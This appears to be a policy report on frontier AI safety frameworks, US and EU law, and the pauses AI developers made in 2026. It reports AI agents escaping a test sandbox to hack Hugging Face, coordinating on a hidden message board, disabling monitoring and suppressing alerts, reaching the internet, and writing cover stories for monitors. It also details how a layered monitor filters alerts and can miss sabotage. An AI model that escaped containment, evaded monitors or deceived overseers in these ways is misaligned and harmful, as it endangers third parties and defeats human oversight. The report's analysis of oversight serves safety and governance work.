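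None of these policies promises advance notice of changes. Anthropic can publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. Under the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, a change can be in effect for a month before outsiders see it. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which does not clearly give the committee power to reject them.

A company could fix this by promising to publish any change that weakens a safeguard 60 days before it takes effect, while letting changes that strengthen one take effect at once. Employees, customers and governments would then have time to object, and managers could not relax a test in the same week a model failed it. It would be hard to decide which changes count as weakening, since most rewrites strengthen some safeguards and weaken others, as version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy did.

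### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

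The framework has to cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the developer decides what it will do about that risk, and could promise anything from halting training to holding a meeting if monitoring fails.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. These include a case very close to failed oversight, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to report such deception if it detects it, but does not have to stop using the model.

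The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, so a single violation would cost less than most pauses. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53 and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

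New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was stronger than California's law because it banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the company's own policy. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties close to California's. New York now requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours.

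Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer listed it with the California and New York laws that the company had supported, and encouraged states to converge on the laws' common safeguards. Audits make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its framework. But SB 315 does not appear to add a duty to halt, and a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework.

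### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include losing control of a model. The law leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

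Under the code, a developer defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, with a margin for error. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. Of the four texts, only the code makes stopping the default after an unsafe result.

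Whether it covers failed oversight depends on how the developer writes its criteria. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Such a document could contain a concrete trigger, such as monitors catching less than 90 percent of planted sabotage. OpenAI has not published a document with a threshold like that.

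The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failed oversight may matter most when a company uses a model to help build its successor, but the Act mainly regulates models on the European market and may not cover one used only in the company's American offices.

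| Law | Does a developer have to stop if oversight fails? | What it must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if its own framework says so | Publish and follow the framework; report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if its own framework says so | Much the same as in California, with faster reporting |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently not | Accept independent audits |
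| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it determines that the risk is unacceptable | Otherwise, justify to the Commission why the risk is acceptable |

### When a company weakens its clause

Under the invented clause from the start of this report, the company must stop using the model for research and stop training its successor unless reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors. In one hypothetical case, the reviewers find 70 on 1 March. The company keeps training for two days while its managers argue. On 3 March, they lower the pass mark to 65 and declare the model has passed. On 2 April, 30 days later, they publish the new text with a short justification.

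The company met the deadline in California's SB 53 for publishing a changed framework, and it has complied with its current framework since 3 March. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the two days before that. He could also sue if the company misled the public in the meantime, for instance by claiming that its reviewers still met the original standard, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. He could not use the law to make the company restore the old pass mark.

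Even those two days count only if the clause is in the document the company published to comply with SB 53. Companies can keep their more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework but, as Not For Private Gain points out, not in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that exposes OpenAI to penalties. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. This separation is defensible, because a company that faced fines for each ambitious goal it missed would publish fewer of them. But it also makes the law least likely to enforce the promises most relevant to failed oversight.

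New York's law would produce much the same result. In Illinois, an auditor arriving in April would find that the company met its current pass mark. If the auditor could also examine the test records and publish what they showed, the public would learn that the company had lowered the mark two days after a failure.

The EU's rules would cause the company the most difficulty. If it had signed the code, it would have to send the revised framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, long before the public saw it. Officials could ask why 65 errors were enough when the company had required 90 two days earlier. Lowering the threshold would not make the risk acceptable, so they could demand evidence, test the model themselves and seek its withdrawal from sale. They might be unable to seek the withdrawal of a model that only the company's research team had used.

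If the company were OpenAI, the restructuring agreements would add another obstacle, and OpenAI can't rewrite them the way it can rewrite its own policies. The Safety and Security Committee could object to the new mark, and the attorneys general could ask whether the directors had considered only the mission when they accepted that mark.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. These laws apply to any business, regardless of what it wrote in its framework, so a developer could not escape them by weakening a clause.

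California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation and, more important, a court order requiring OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. If he wins, a judge could impose conditions on how a frontier developer tests its models, which no American AI law currently does.

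A lawsuit is a slow response to failing oversight, though. California sued four months after the attack, and a judge would still have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office still did not know the full scope of the problem, because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

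Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is a legitimate use of evidence, but it gives other developers a reason to publish less about their own monitoring. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, partly remedy this by leaving developers less choice about what to publish.

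### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

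None of these terms obliges a company to stop when oversight fails. An auditor and a board committee would at least give someone outside management a reason to ask about the failure. The accord has also had some practical effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord.

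### What outside assessors can see and publish

The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November work under different terms, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What limits its work or its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models could covertly subvert its safeguards, and whether monitors would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
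| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It covers one run, which is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

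Apollo's terms protect it better than they might seem to, because it can report redactions and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what an employee said, and explain how these limit the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which is more than they learn from an ordinary system card.

The agreements still fall well short of the "employee-like access" for independent evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four appear to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.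 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to be critical of their former employer, but their account of the restrictions matches the published terms.

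OpenAI did not ask any of the four assessors to check whether it follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes. This is the most important gap for a fallback clause, because the assessors may discover that a monitor has stopped working but won't report whether OpenAI then did what it had promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to checking this by covering how test results inform release decisions.

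Anthropic's reviewers can publish more freely but have less influence over timing. When outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory, the reviewers see nearly everything and can publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in the company. But after submitting the report to its board and Trust, Anthropic has a week to send it to the reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. Their verdict can therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, when the model may already have been in use for more than a month. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the model is used.

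Even with better access, investigators may have more material than they can review themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They began with two days on site and ended with six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents involved in the incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them.

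## The pauses and delays of 2026

The incident that METR's investigators examined at OpenAI also led to several of the company's pauses in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their models about a dozen times that year, and Meta held back a release. Only one of these decisions was clearly based on a rule the company had already published.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by running AI agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four services OpenAI has not named,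 and that agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board OpenAI's staff did not know about. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then had the security company CrowdStrike check its account of the attack, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to assess the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

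### What OpenAI stopped

Most of the details below come from OpenAI itself, particularly its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming | Matching clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | Failures in use that tests had missed | Not stated | Not stated; access returned several weeks before the disclosure | Safeguards that do better in a replay of past failures | None |
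| Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet (July) | The Hugging Face attack | Runs without those abilities | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", other work case by case | Each workload meets new security controls | None |
| Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements (7 August) | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Astra work that met the requirements | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | A move to more secure environments | Preparedness Framework, in part |
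| RL on the latest models meant for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Preparedness Framework, if Astra was the reason |
| The largest planned RL run (August) | The same | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | None |
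| Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models (September) | A model in training reached the internet | Not stated | OpenAI gave no end date at the time | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | None |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not stated | OpenAI gave no new date at the time | Not stated | Frontier Governance Framework, in general terms |

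Of the 2026 pauses, the pause of Astra work on 7 August most clearly matches a written commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes several days of tests and a conclusion reached only the night before the announcement.

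OpenAI's framework applies once a model reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI acted earlier, as soon as it could not rule this out. However, it stopped only part of the Astra work, although it had promised to halt development.

According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, the company restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, formally named Astra a Critical model on 1 September, and began releasing it two days later. The strictest limits therefore applied while OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, and it had lifted some of them by the time it was sure. That is consistent with the framework if the new safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI made that judgement itself.

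It is harder to say whether a clause required the two-week RL pause. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results as reasons and, as Forlini reports, told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The framework required at least some kind of pause if Astra's results were the main reason, but no published rule required one if the attack was.

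The hold on the largest run came closest to a fallback for failed oversight. OpenAI postponed the run by default and used smaller ones to learn how the models behaved, how well aligned they were and whether the safeguards worked. But it did not say in advance what results would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the run restarted because the evidence was convincing.

Accounts differ on what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's own report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the company's internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Both accounts describe a failure of containment, with models reaching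 places they should not have.

A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns.

### The monitor OpenAI built

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, which was mainly staff use of frontier models and frontier RL runs. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Its replacement system checks activity in four stages, which Business Today and OpenAI describe:

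1. Activation classifiers, a kind of probe, check every token the model produces.
2. Reviewer models read the reasoning and tool use in any case the classifiers flag.
3. Investigating agents read the full transcript to see what a series of actions adds up to, and decide whether a person needs to look.
4. Staff on call examine the alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

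The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It covers RL runs, tests, any use of Astra with tools and, more recently, staff use of Codex.

The stages are meant to filter out false alarms. In the earlier example, a million sessions include ten cases of sabotage and produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the reviewer models dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and the investigating agents dismiss 90 percent of the rest, only about ten reach staff.

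Each stage can also dismiss real cases. If each of the three automated stages passes on 95 percent of the sabotage it receives, about 86 percent reaches staff (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or eight or nine of the ten real cases. The first stage matters most because the later ones only receive what it flags. If its classifiers can't recognise some kind of misbehaviour, better investigators won't help.

The system's overhead of about 20 percent applies only to inference, the computing power used to run a model rather than update it. In a training run that spent half its compute on inference, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company says it won't pass this cost on to customers.

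OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today reports that the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to respond, they would have had more than a day left before the breach.

That is a large margin, but OpenAI built the monitor after the attack, so it already knew what to look for. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched, whereas agents in a new attack might notice the monitor and change their approach.

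The September incident was a better test because it was unplanned. A model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

OpenAI's eighteen-minute response was much faster than in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. But the response time covers only incidents the monitor catches. To estimate how many the monitor misses, OpenAI would have to stage escapes, including some unlike the attacks it already knows about.

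### What Anthropic and Meta held back

On 30 July, Anthropic admitted that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

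Anthropic described its other limits in November.

| What Anthropic limited | Trigger | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming | Matching clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments (summer) | Followed the discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations | Not stated | Several weeks for the RL environments | Not stated | None |
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Sale of existing models | Until the filters improve | Better filters | None that required it |
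| Full internal use of one frontier model | The model needed more testing | Limited internal use | Not stated | More testing | None that required it |
| Pretraining of the next model | No incident; a "higher standard of safety" | Smaller research projects and current products | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work | None that required it |

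The pretraining delay affects the most important work, and Anthropic has explained how it is using the time. Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Gangwar adds that it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters meant to protect its models from theft.

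None of these measures shows whether Anthropic can supervise its next model. Fixing 18,000 security issues makes the model harder to steal, and probably makes it harder for the model to escape, but doesn't help reviewers find mistakes in the model's research. Moving more than 100 people could help, depending on what they achieve by January.

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining before it declared, on 10 November, that it had met its automated R&D threshold. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. The declaration therefore cannot have triggered the delay, although the company may have seen the threshold approaching. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, and Amodei's November essay also mentioned alignment.

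The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the company has not said what would satisfy it. Amodei made a broader promise in the same essay, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know if it could no longer build AI safely. The promise includes no test for when to stop, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether its belief had changed.

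Less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company during a security test by the startup Irregular, because a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. The incident may have contributed to the delay, but the reported explanation is too general to connect the delay to Meta's policy.

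### Whether failing oversight caused any of them

No developer is known to have stopped because a measurement showed that its oversight had become too weak. OpenAI did discover a weakness in its safeguards, which checked one action at a time, but it did so by watching the long-running model misbehave. In July, the company had left some of its tests unmonitored, so those tests had no monitor whose performance could have declined. Astra's pause in August followed a test of its hacking ability. In September, the monitor worked but the containment failed.

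Of the pauses and delays of 2026, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a response to failing oversight. It followed a test that apparently showed the model did not stay within its limits. But the test detected the problem, so the result is evidence of misalignment, not of failing oversight. A model that broke its limits without the test detecting it would be more worrying.

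In September, OpenAI measured a decline in oversight with Astra but released the model anyway. Later that month, a training run reached the internet for a few minutes, which led to a much wider pause.

Incidents may be more likely than a decline in oversight to stop work, because they are harder to ignore or keep private. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI would notice if its monitors went from catching 95 percent of sabotage to catching 70 percent.

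Public pressure can't explain every case, though. OpenAI had paused the long-running model and restored access before it told the public about either, and Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay of pretraining. Incidents don't always lead to pauses either. After the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a security test in May. The model had guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google does not appear to have announced a pause in response.

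### Who decided that work could resume

In the cases where work is known to have resumed, the company itself decided that it was safe. OpenAI restored access to the long-running model after its replay test, and judged for itself that the misbehaviour its new safeguards missed was low in severity. In one missed case, a model found that a resource had disappeared, connected to the same user's other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. OpenAI may be right that this did little harm, but an outside reviewer might have taken attempts to enter colleagues' machines more seriously.

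When the monitor for that model pauses a session, the user can let it continue if they judge the alarm false. The user knows the task well and can quickly spot a false alarm, but also wants the work finished. OpenAI has continued to adjust the system to interrupt people less often, and says this has not weakened the safeguards.

Outsiders had little influence on the restarts in August. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to assess how the agents behaved during the attack, and their findings appeared on 26 August. The two-week pause had apparently ended by then, and the largest run restarted two days later. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier and used them, but it had not asked either group to approve a restart.

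Anthropic's January decision will be harder for outsiders to check because the company never published its original schedule. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company can confirm when pretraining would have started or when it does start. It still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could confirm the dates and examine the results of the security and alignment work if the company gave them access to both. Anthropic would still make the decision, but the public would know what it was based on.

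### What the stops cost

The pauses set back OpenAI's work and cost it money. OpenAI lost two weeks of RL on models meant for release and delayed its largest run. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the 20 percent monitoring overhead will continue as long as the system runs. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also postponed any revenue from the model.

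Amodei described a larger sacrifice in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Outsiders can't easily test his estimate.

The companies also limited how far the pauses and delays set them back. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will make up some, but far from all, of the six weeks. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the delay affects a model that would not have reached customers for some time. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining major market indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

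Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with that much money can afford to start a training run six weeks late. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if its oversight failed and nobody knew how long a repair would take.

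### What staff say about unreleased models

By late November, some employees wanted their companies to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

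Their main concern is that people are losing the ability to supervise the models. One researcher said that if models keep getting smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safeguards would then stop working. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy monitors.

That last claim goes beyond what OpenAI has published about Astra, which evaded its monitors mostly in experiments where OpenAI had told it to. The sources are anonymous, and no other outlet appears to have independently confirmed the account. Still, neither company denied it in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and mentioned the delay to pretraining.

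Employees have also debated whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly and use them only inside the companies. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but staff who can't reliably supervise them would still use them, possibly to build their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Yet when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it announced only that it was cancelling the public release. Anthropic has limited internal use of one frontier model, but has not said what the model may still do or which test results would lift the limit.

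## Competition between developers and proposals for shared limits

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that competition restricts how far a company can slow down on its own. In November 2026, their leaders proposed limits for every frontier developer, which would let a company whose oversight fell behind stop without losing its place to a rival. The case for shared limits is strongest if one company pausing alone would make the world less safe, which depends on how rivals respond.

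### The argument against pausing alone

Several companies can build models at or near the frontier, so development continues if one of them pauses. Customers and researchers may move to the companies that carry on, and the extra revenue helps pay for those companies' next models. The paused company can no longer test its safety methods on the most capable systems, and it loses influence over what the industry and legislators consider normal. If only the careful companies pause, a careless one is more likely to build the most dangerous model first.

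Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would still oppose it, competition is not his main objection.

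An invented example shows how much a rival's behaviour would have to change for a lone pause to backfire. Two developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. One developer pauses and uses the time to cut its own chance to 1 percent. If the rival carries on exactly as before, the total falls to 5.95 percent. The total rises only if the rival's chance climbs above about 8.8 percent:

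> 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0884) ≈ 9.75%

The pause would therefore have to make the rival about three-quarters more dangerous. A pause that achieves less for safety leaves much less room.

| The paused developer cuts its own chance from 5% to | The pause backfires if the rival's chance rises from 5% to more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% |
| 2% | 7.9% |
| 3% | 7.0% |
| 4% | 6.0% |

The number of rivals matters too. With four rivals at 5 percent each, a pause that cuts the paused developer's chance to 1 percent raises the total if every rival's chance rises above about 6 percent. Rivals' chances could also fall if the paused developer publishes what it has learned. If it has a single rival, whose chance drops to 4 percent, the total is just under 5 percent.

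### What rivals gain from a pause

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. With leads this short, a rival can quickly overtake a company that pauses, but the rival would soon have built a similar model anyway. The pause makes the rival more dangerous only if the rival becomes less careful, or uses the customers and staff it gains to build something more capable than it otherwise would have.

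Companies outside the leading group can also catch up. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported in November that the base model of its MAI-2, the version that has only been pretrained, predicted text about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it had probably planned them long before, so they aren't evidence that Google sped up because its rivals were slowing down.

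The evidence on staff comes mostly from Amodei. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a pause could attract researchers and make rivals more careful, which would lower their chance of causing a catastrophe. thezvi suspects that some candidates mention safety practices to fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false impression of how much the practices matter.

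The companies expect a pause to cost them money. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Neither company appears to have published an estimate of the cost.

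Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, but index funds were buying at the time, and the prospectus had disclosed a delay in October, so the price may already have reflected it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, and links the falls to Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic had also told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

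None of this shows that a pause would make a rival three-quarters more dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured how one company's safeguards change when another pauses, so the argument against a company pausing on its own relies on a plausible effect of unknown size.

### A mathematical model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a simplified version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. All the teams share a level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing to a rival. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care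 who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If there are two teams and they know each other's skill, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows:

> Leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it chose a higher level, the other team would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, which cuts the chance of disaster to 50 percent.

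Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. Greater enmity between teams can also increase it. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't calculate exactly how much safety to give up.

Their rules also apply to a lone pause, if the leader can publicly commit to a safety level and the other team believes it. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, if the leader commits to a safety level of 0.3, the other team can win with a level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to about 90 percent. If the leader commits to 0.8, the other team can win with a level just under 0.6. Going lower would only raise the risk of a disaster, which would take away its victory, so the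 chance of disaster falls to about 40 percent.

In this model, the careful team loses whether its sacrifice is small or large, but a small sacrifice makes things worse and a large one makes them better. The result depends on the other team using its new advantage to be safer. A real company might instead move even faster, and it might have a third competitor close behind. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which isn't true when several companies run powerful AI systems at once.

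### Clauses that adjust to rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to take their rivals into account well before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide information to show that they are.

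OpenAI's promise therefore applies unless the company can justify an exception. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". He did not mention the exception, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it.

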